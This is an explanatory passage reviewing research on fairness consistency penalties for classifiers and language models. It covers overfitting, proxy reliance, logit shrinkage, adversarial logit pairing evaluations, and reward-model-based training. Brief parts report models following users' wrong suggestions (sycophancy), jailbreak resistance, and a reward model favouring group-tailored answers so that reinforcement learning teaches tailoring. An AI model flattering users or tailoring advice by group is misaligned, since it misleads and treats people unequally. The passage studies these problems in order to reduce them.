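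A poor estimate of a person's background can also make a correction disappear. Generali Lince and colleagues tested this with their method for adjusting predictions after training. Adding random error to each person's estimated ability raised unfairness only mildly, but when they gradually mixed the biased feature into the estimate, the adjusted predictions returned to the original, unfair ones. If a bank's estimate of an applicant's background already includes the short tenure caused by her age, her older copy will have a short tenure too.

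When the edits are unrealistic, a model can learn to treat the edited copies like their originals, so the penalty falls during training while the gap between its predictions on originals and on realistic copies stays the same.

### Agreement only on the training data

A penalty can also stop working because the model fits its training data too well. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) studied MinDiff, a penalty that compares two groups' scores among examples with the positive label. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the sensitive feature. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1.5 substantially narrowed the gap between the two groups' false negative rates for small networks, but had almost no effect for large ones.

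The large networks classified every training image correctly, so there was no difference in errors left to penalize, although differences remained on new images. Stopping training earlier, penalizing large network weights and keeping the training loss above a floor all helped. Veldanda and colleagues note that the problem affects fairness measures based on errors but not demographic parity.

A consistency penalty compares predictions, so it can stay above zero even when the model classifies both members of a training pair correctly. But a penalty on probabilities, unlike one on logits, nearly vanishes once both probabilities are close to 0 or both are close to 1. Predictions can then differ again between new applicants and their counterfactuals, because the model is less certain about them.

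Agreement learned on training pairs may also not carry over to new ones. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, found that large networks for face recognition and medical diagnosis overfitted to fairness objectives. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes constrained models that were less fair than the baseline on test data. Stronger constraints reduced accuracy further but did little to improve fairness on new data.

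### Reliance that moves to other features

The model can rely more heavily on a proxy that the edit leaves unchanged, as Jung and colleagues' classifier did with hair length. The penalty then changes the model but may not change who gets the worse outcome. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses a simplified linear model trained on edited copies to work out when edits that cover only some features make particular groups worse off.

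Suppose a model adds up three pieces of evidence: sound evidence with a strength of 1, housing with 1.5 and tenure with 1. For applicants whose housing points to the wrong decision but whose tenure points to the right one, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the decision is right. If the edits remove only the model's reliance on tenure, the total becomes −0.5 and the decision is wrong. For applicants whose housing and tenure both point to the wrong decision, the total rises from −1.5 to −0.5, but the decision is still wrong. Alavi proves that covering more features never lowers accuracy for the worst-off group in this model, although accuracy can fall for other groups.

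The flip rate can be zero despite this reliance. If the sound evidence has a strength of 2 and the two other features 1.5 each, reversing either feature alone leaves a total of 2, but reversing both gives −1. When the two features always agree in the data, editing them one at a time flips no decisions, even though together they can outweigh the sound evidence.

Text classifiers show similar effects when a word list is incomplete, as with the held-out identity terms discussed earlier. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers to give stable predictions when words are replaced by similar ones. Adding gender swaps made true positive rates more equal when predicting occupations from biographies. On toxic comments, it raised the equalised odds measure, a sum of differences between groups, from 0.184 to 0.237, which is less fair. The researchers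 suggest this is because the swaps did not cover sexual orientation or non-binary gender. The version without gender swaps had a lower AUC (0.913 versus 0.947), so it may look fairer partly because it is worse at separating toxic comments from harmless ones.

More general penalties can fail similarly. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) used synthetic data to test penalties on model weights. When an unwanted feature carried about the same information as two legitimate ones that the developer had not identified, a penalty favouring few features put all the weight on the unwanted one.

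### Smaller logits, same decisions

As in the earlier example of halved logits, the gap can shrink without any decision changing. Dividing logits of 0.2 and −0.2 by 100 cuts their difference from 0.4 to 0.004, but they still lead to opposite decisions.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, show why pairing encourages this. If all logits share a scale γ and a pair's unscaled logits differ by d, the squared penalty and its slope are

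$$L=\tfrac12\gamma^2d^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma}=\gamma d^2.$$

Unless d is zero, training can always reduce this penalty by moving γ towards zero. The task loss counteracts this, because confident correct predictions require large logits.

In one image classifier, adding logit pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02, which reduced their typical size by about 30%. Any gap measured in logits would shrink by the same proportion, even if the classifier's decisions stayed the same. Penalizing large logits directly, without pairing, gave slightly more than half of pairing's improvement in robustness.

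Rescaling a model's logits after training has the same effect on the gap. Wasif and colleagues divide their model's logits by a constant chosen on validation data, to make its probabilities more accurate, and mention this step only for their own method. If the constant is greater than 1 and they measured the gap after dividing, the division accounts for part of their method's advantage on the gap, but it does not affect the flip rate.

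### The lesson of adversarial logit pairing

The fairness penalty descends from adversarial logit pairing, which had a well-known failure of this general kind. Kannan and colleagues reported that a classifier trained with adversarial logit pairing on a large collection of photographs correctly classified 27.9% of images altered to cause a particular mistake. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, searched longer for such alterations to the same images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. They tested the publicly released model. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told them that the original figures came from different, unreleased models.

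Such a test starts with an image and changes it step by step in whatever direction increases the error. Pairing sometimes made the error vary more irregularly from one alteration to the next, so a short search stalled before finding a harmful one. Harmful alterations still existed, and the model had not become much more robust.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* found the same problem in the simpler methods, which pair random images or penalize large logits. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack with penalized logits fell from 70.6% in the standard test to 5.0% in a longer test with many starting points. Adversarial pairing did better in that test. When combined with training on altered images, it kept 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.2% without pairing, but this improvement was much smaller than Kannan and colleagues had reported.

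If a sensitive attribute has two values and the edit is fixed, there is only one edited copy to test, so no search is needed. A test that has to search among many ages or possible mediator values can stall. Wasif and colleagues report that a search for harmful changes to mediators flipped 9.3% of decisions with their method and 21.7% with one alternative. They used 20 search steps, the same number as the default test that adversarial logit pairing had passed. Their network is small and probably easier to search, but a longer search would make the result more convincing.

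### Checks that separate the causes

The easiest check is to record λ at every epoch and note which epoch the final model comes from. A developer can also compare individual predictions at λ = 0 and at the largest weight. If they are identical, the penalty did not affect the classifier. Comparing accuracy is not enough to show this, because two models can have the same accuracy and still make different predictions.

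Alavi suggests comparing each edit with a placebo, an edit that should make no difference. For the loan model, the generator could make a copy of an applicant in her own age group. If that changes the logit as much as switching her age group does, the measured gap is mostly generator error. Wasif and colleagues' results contain a hint of such error. As they increased the edit from 5% to 50% of its full size, the gap rose almost in a straight line from 0.0015 to 0.0050. The line still gives a gap of about 0.001 when extended back to an edit of size zero, where the two copies should be identical.

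| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Find the epoch of the final model | It comes before the penalty starts | The penalty never affected this model |
| Measure the gap at λ = 0 with full-size, realistic edits | It is near zero | There was little to remove |
| Test all models on one fixed set of copies | The models' gaps become equal | The generator changed, not the classifier |
| Compare the edited group with real members of the other group | They are easy to tell apart | The edits are too small or unrealistic |
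| Measure the gap on training records and on new ones | It is small only in training | The model overfitted to the training pairs |
| Edit the proxies too, separately and together | The flip rate rises with λ | The model relies more on proxies |
| Divide the gap by the standard deviation of the logits | The ratio stays the same while the gap falls | The logits shrank |

More than one cause can be present, so a developer should run all of these checks even if the first one finds a problem.

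A developer can test the whole procedure by planting an effect in the data. They change some training labels so that repayment depends on age group by a known amount, give the model access to age group, and include it in the edit. Ordinary training should then produce a clear gap, and a working penalty should shrink it as λ rises. If the gap stays the same at λ = 1.6, the training procedure is at fault. If it shrinks, the procedure can work, and the penalty's lack of effect on the original data more likely means that there was little to remove or that the edits didn't capture it.

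## Consistency penalties for models that write free text

A consistency penalty for a loan classifier can subtract the scores given to the two members of a counterfactual pair. A language model produces text instead, and differences in wording don't reliably measure differences in content. Suppose a man and a woman each ask how a fixed-rate mortgage differs from a variable-rate one. The two answers may share hardly a sentence and still give the same advice, or they may be almost identical except that the woman's answer adds that a fixed rate is safer for women.

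### When two different answers agree

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even a repeated prompt gets varying answers. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, 100 times per topic, each time describing a different fictional American as the person asking. They converted the answers to lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how similar those lists were. The models' average similarity ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. Because random variation also lowers these scores, the researchers repeated each question 100 times with one description as a baseline. Only variation beyond that baseline can be attributed to who is asking.

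Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, define agreement by substance. Let x and x′ be two prompts that differ only in a group word, Y the model's answer, and H(Y) the answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The model is counterfactually invariant if, for every h,

$$P(H(Y)=h\mid x)\;\approx\;P(H(Y)=h\mid x').$$

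Individual answers may differ, but each kind of answer must be about equally likely under both prompts. Nobody has a general way to compute H, so training needs a substitute. Demir and colleagues use a reward model's score.

### Reward models and the training that uses them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers usually train it on people's rankings of two answers to the same prompt. The first answer's score minus the second's gives the predicted log-odds that people prefer the first answer.

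Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Demir and colleagues use a variant called GRPO, in which the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely, without ever comparing the woman's answers with the man's.

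The reward model can itself be inconsistent. Demir and colleagues scored answers that had no group words to swap, each under both prompts of its pair. The same answer scored on average 0.243 higher under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. Answers scored higher under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%. For two answers to the same prompt, a difference of 0.24 would mean a 56% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

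This average difference does not affect GRPO, which subtracts anything that all answers to a prompt share, but GRPO is affected by a smaller bonus that answers receive under the prompt they were written for. Answers written for a white prompt scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the black one, while answers written for a black prompt scored only 0.153 higher under the white one. The midpoint of these gains is the general preference of 0.24, and half the difference between them, about 0.09, is the bonus. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15. Demir and colleagues infer that the reward model gives higher scores to content tailored to the group in the prompt, so GRPO trains the language model to tailor its answers.

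### Which prompts should get the same answer

Some requests should get different answers for different groups. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts, 1,636 differing in race (black or white) and 946 in gender (female or male), and gave each pair one of three labels.

| Label | Pairs | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Both prompts should get the same substance | Cooking instructions |
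| Dependent | 379 | A correct answer depends on the group | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is reasonable | Advice before a blind date |

Dependent pairs are the free-text version of asymmetric pairs. A pair also counts as dependent if the group changes a health risk, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. The prompts came mostly from public collections of health questions and general requests. One language model wrote the pairs, and another labelled them using a policy the researchers developed with domain experts. The researchers acknowledge that the labels depend on debatable judgements about when a group should matter.

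### From matching words to matching rewards

Demir and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with four objectives that link the two prompts. Response matching is the closest to the penalties for classifiers. It takes an answer written for either prompt and compares, at each position, the model's probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) under both prompts:

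$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{JS}(q_t,q'_t)\right].$$

Here q_t and q′_t are the two sets of probabilities after the same opening words, JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, and |y| is the answer's length. The penalty also discourages harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she".

The other three objectives compare rewards, so the wording of the answers can differ. Reward symmetrization scores every answer under both prompts, changing any group words in the answer to match each prompt, and trains on the average of the two scores. The average does not penalize a gap between the scores, so an answer that scores 10 and 2, for an average of 6, ranks above one that scores 5 under both prompts.

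Reward expectation matching penalizes the squared difference between the average reward for answers to the woman's prompt and the average reward for answers to the man's. But the reward model is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so nothing in its training puts scores for different prompts on a common scale.

The fourth objective therefore compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let y be an answer to x, y′ an answer to x′, r the reward, and τ the rule that swaps group words. The penalty is

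$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

If x is the woman's prompt, the first term measures whether her answers score better or worse than the man's answers would as responses to her prompt. The second term makes the same comparison under the man's prompt. Demir and colleagues call this transformed reward expectation matching, shortened here to same-prompt matching.

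Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, the answers are equally good, but the reward model adds 0.24 to every answer's score under the man's prompt. In the second, the language model tailors its answers to each prompt, and each set of answers scores 0.5 higher under the prompt it was written for.

| | Equal answers, biased scale | Tailored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's prompt: her answers, his answers | 5.00, 5.00 | 5.0, 4.5 |
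| Man's prompt: his answers, her answers | 5.24, 5.24 | 5.0, 4.5 |
| Gap in reward expectation matching | 0.24 | 0 |
| Gaps in same-prompt matching | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Reward expectation matching penalizes the harmless case but not the tailored one, while same-prompt matching does the reverse. However, same-prompt matching compares only average rewards, so it could miss the difference between a warm, vague answer and a blunt, technical one if the two earn equal rewards under both prompts. The swap rule also changes only explicit words such as "she" or "black", not names.

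During training, these penalties become corrections to each answer's reward, multiplied by a weight α. Suppose rewards within each group of 16 answers have a standard deviation of 2, and the man's answers score 1 point higher on average than the woman's. In ordinary GRPO, an answer 2 points above its group's average counts as 1.0 in the update. With reward expectation matching and α = 0.1, it counts as roughly 0.8 in the man's group and 1.2 in the woman's. Both groups still move towards answers the reward model scores highly, but at different speeds. When the man's answers score higher than the woman's under his prompt, same-prompt matching also gives her answers credit for scoring well under that prompt, so it can change which answers training favours.

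Like λ, α depends on the scale of what it multiplies. The correction is a product of two reward differences, so doubling the reward model's scale would quadruple the correction but leave the ordinary GRPO term unchanged.

### Helpfulness and bias rose together

Demir and colleagues started with a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. They trained it on 10,000 conversations that never mention people, to give it as little bias as possible. The resulting model was consistent but unhelpful. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on invariant pairs with each method, and tested the models on pairs held out from training.

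Ordinary GRPO raised the average reward on prompts that mention no group, so the model became more helpful. It also produced the largest counterfactual gap, measured on logits, on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions. Its accuracy on questions that require equal treatment of groups was the lowest of the five methods. The four other objectives reached a similar reward with less bias. They slowed the growth of the gap, but none restored the model's initial consistency, and with reward expectation matching the gap still ended far above its starting value.

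Response matching did well on these forced-choice tests but poorly on open answers. Its penalty averages over the whole answer, so small differences at each position can look negligible. If the two prompts lead to a different word only 1% of the time at each step, a 500-word answer has a 99% chance of diverging somewhere, and everything after that point builds on different text. In one published example, a white person and a Black person each ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. The average divergence between next-word probabilities was only 0.005, against a maximum of about 0.69, but the Black person's answer recommended Black-led institutions and churches and quoted statistics about how Black people save.

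Three language models scored the open answers on substance, assumed capability, tone and unrequested comments about the group. Same-prompt matching scored highest and ordinary GRPO lowest. When asked how to help a grandmother find a Medicare plan, the model trained with ordinary GRPO recommended "culturally competent" support and special programmes if she was black, but not if she was white. It scored 47 out of 100 on this pair, compared with 95 for same-prompt matching, which gave similar advice for both grandmothers.

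The judges' scores are noisy. On the starting model's answers to invariant prompts, all three judges gave the same rating 81% of the time. But most ratings were near the top of the scale, so much of this agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26 on these prompts and 0.39 on dependent prompts. Averaging over many answers reduces random noise but not errors that the judges share. Each judge also saw only one answer of a pair and had to estimate whether it would have been different for the other group. A judge can spot a stereotype this way, but will easily miss that one group got shorter or less specific advice.

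### Doubling the weight

Demir and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with same-prompt matching. Larger weights narrowed the gap on yes-or-no decisions, but at 0.2 the reward, the judges' invariance scores, and accuracy on questions that require equal treatment all fell. Invariance scores can fall under a penalty meant to improve them because the penalty acts on average rewards, which a model can bring closer together without giving the same advice.

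The researchers chose 0.1, which gave the highest judge score and a reward close to that of ordinary GRPO. Since they also used the judge score to compare methods, this choice may slightly favour same-prompt matching.

### When the group should matter

A model trained only on invariant pairs might learn to ignore group words everywhere, as Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier did when it began to miss insults. To test this, Demir and colleagues trained models on a mixture of invariant prompts, dependent prompts and prompts that mentioned no group. They applied the consistency objective only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for the rest.

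On dependent prompts, the judges' score for ordinary GRPO fell during training, mainly because of poorer judgement and tone. Models trained with symmetrization or same-prompt matching scored close to the starting model and used group information as much as the ordinary GRPO model did. Both also scored higher than ordinary GRPO on agnostic prompts, under the judges' standard for invariant answers and under their standard for dependent answers.

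The forced-choice results were less favourable. On questions where the right answer treats groups differently, such as those about legally supported distinctions, ordinary GRPO and symmetrization became more accurate, while same-prompt matching remained less accurate than both. The objectives had reduced the gap on yes-or-no decisions when training used only invariant pairs, but now the gap ended at the same level under all three methods. Limiting the penalty to the right pairs therefore protected the open answers on dependent prompts but lost the reduction in the yes-or-no gap.

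### Training towards the answer to a clean prompt

Another approach trains the model to answer a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would have answered without the cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used this on GPT-3.5, with a user's suggested answer as the cue. They had the model reason through questions without the suggestion, then added a suggestion to each question and fine-tuned the model to reproduce its earlier reasoning.

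Before training, a suggestion made the model choose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often on tasks not used in training. Training cut this to 3 points, a reduction of 86%. Accuracy without suggestions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but it fell by a similar amount, to 61.1%, in a control model trained on its own answers to clean prompts. The method has no weight λ, but the share of consistency examples in the training data plays a similar role. Changing this share had little effect, and 2,000 examples among 100,000 worked nearly as well as an even mixture.

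Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, repeated this output matching on newer models and added a version that works on activations, the numbers a network computes internally:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with cue})-h^{\,0}_{t,l}(\text{clean prompt})\big\rVert^2.$$

Here h is the activation at position t and layer l, and h⁰ is the original model's activation, which stays fixed during training. The penalty covers only the words that both prompts share at the end. Its weight was 0.0001, compared with 1 for output matching, because small changes to activations can greatly alter behaviour.

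The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not follow a user's wrong suggestion. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of one relative to the other. Here the preferred answer was the answer to the clean prompt, and it was paired with the answer to the prompt with the suggestion.

| Model | Before | Output matching | Activation matching | DPO |
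|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

Accuracy on a broad knowledge test changed by −1.2 to +1.8 points with output matching and by −2.5 to +1.9 points with activation matching. The clean answers need to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on the same test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

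The method only partly carries over from users' opinions to sensitive attributes such as group membership. Demir and colleagues point out that it assumes a clean prompt exists and the model answers it well. When a prompt names no group, the model may still give the answer that suits the group it treats as the default, and training would then push it to give everyone that answer.

### Agreement without accuracy

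Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, studied a task that includes both kinds of cue. Language models rated teachers from lesson transcripts, with an irrelevant sentence about the teacher added. A sentence about the teacher's formal education moved one model's ratings by 1.48 points on a seven-point scale. On classroom management, all seven models gave the same lessons lower average ratings when the teacher was described as a white woman than as a Black man, by 0.04 to 0.47 points. Gender alone does not explain the difference, because all seven also rated white women below Black women, by 0.13 to 0.43 points. Demir and colleagues' reward model, by contrast, favoured white prompts, so a developer cannot assume which racial group a model favours.

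Nam and Demszky trained four small models to favour the reasoning they had produced without the sentence over the reasoning they had produced with it. To keep the ratings accurate, they added a loss for predicting the scores that experts had given:

$$\mathcal{L}=1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert scores}}.$$

Dividing by 0.1 gives the usual form, with a penalty weight of 10. The table shows the effect on ratings of instructional support. The gap is the average difference in ratings when an added sentence describes an experienced teacher rather than an inexperienced one. The correlation is between the models' rankings of lessons and the experts' rankings.

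| Model | Gap | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.30 → 0.05 | 1.71 → 1.49 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.47 → 0.04 | 1.51 → 1.80 | 0.21 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3B | 0.79 → 0.15 | 2.45 → 1.23 | 0.13 → 0.16 |
| Llama 8B | 0.23 → 0.04 | 2.46 → 2.20 | 0.08 → 0.21 |

Nam and Demszky report an average reduction in bias of 84% and an average improvement in correlation of 52%. The 52% figure depends heavily on Llama 8B, whose correlation started near zero. For the other three models, the average improvement is about 16%. The gap averages signed differences, so positive and negative differences can cancel out.

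Training for consistency alone gives a more informative comparison. An earlier method that favoured the model's clean answer, without using the expert scores, cut the gap to between 0 and 0.07. But two of the four models then gave every lesson the same rating, and the other two models' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. The result is similar to the lender that gives every applicant a 67% chance of repaying. Demir and colleagues' objectives partly guard against this because they keep the ordinary reward for a good answer in the loss.

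### Correcting the reward model instead

If the reward model causes the tailoring, a developer can try to fix it before training the language model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the reward model when its internal representation of an answer depends on an irrelevant attribute. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains the reward model under a constraint based on demographic parity, equalized odds or counterfactual fairness. It also bounds how much less fair the language model trained on that reward model can become.

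A constraint that equalises the average reward under white and black prompts would remove the general preference of 0.24, which GRPO ignores anyway. It could leave the smaller bonus for tailored answers, which is what trains the language model to treat groups differently. To prevent that, a constraint would have to make the reward model rank the same answers in the same order under both prompts.

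Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train the reward model on additional pairs of answers that differ mainly in superficial ways, such as length or formatting, and label each pair a tie. Other additional pairs differ in qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, so that the model does not become indifferent to everything. Tie labels work like a consistency penalty. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, the loss for a pair whose rewards differ by d is

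$$-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(-d)\;\approx\;\ln 2+\frac{d^2}{8}\quad\text{for small } d,$$

where σ turns a logit into a probability. For small differences this is a squared penalty with a weight of 1/8. For large ones it grows in proportion to |d|, like an absolute penalty.

Correcting one feature of the reward can worsen another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares ways to correct a reward model for style when its choices are used to train a language model. One existing correction made answers 22% shorter than the uncorrected reward did, and 10% shorter than they had been before this training, but the measure for exclamation marks rose by about a third. The paper's method, which adjusts selected neurons in the reward model, avoided that increase but shortened the answers by only 2%. These experiments concern style rather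 than sensitive attributes, but a correction for one group word could have similar side effects on others.

### Cues that training leaves out

Developers cannot write pairs for every cue, so they need to know how well training on one cue carries over to others. Chua and colleagues' training on suggested answers also reduced the effect of eight other cues, by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. It did not make answers to paraphrased questions more consistent. It also barely reduced the influence of the order in which a prompt lists two options, perhaps because the options always appear in some order, so no clean version of the prompt exists.

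Nam and Demszky trained only on sentences about teaching experience. Sensitivity to related facts, such as formal education and certification, fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. The results for race and gender were mixed. The difference in ratings between a white woman and a Black man shrank in three models, from 0.47 to 0.07 in one of them. In Qwen 7B it grew from 0.11 to 0.24, and the effect of a user's proposed rating also rose, from 3.22 to 3.83 points.

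Training a model to reduce bias on one sensitive attribute can also affect its bias on others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on nine attributes. Fairness improved overall, but the training had noticeable spillover effects on attributes it had not targeted. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which compares five AI tutors, found that reinforcement learning for better teaching shifted bias between groups of students without removing it. Cues about first language and immigration produced larger gaps than cues about gender or family income. Demir and colleagues' pairs cover gender and race but not language or immigration, so a tutor trained on them would need separate tests for those two.
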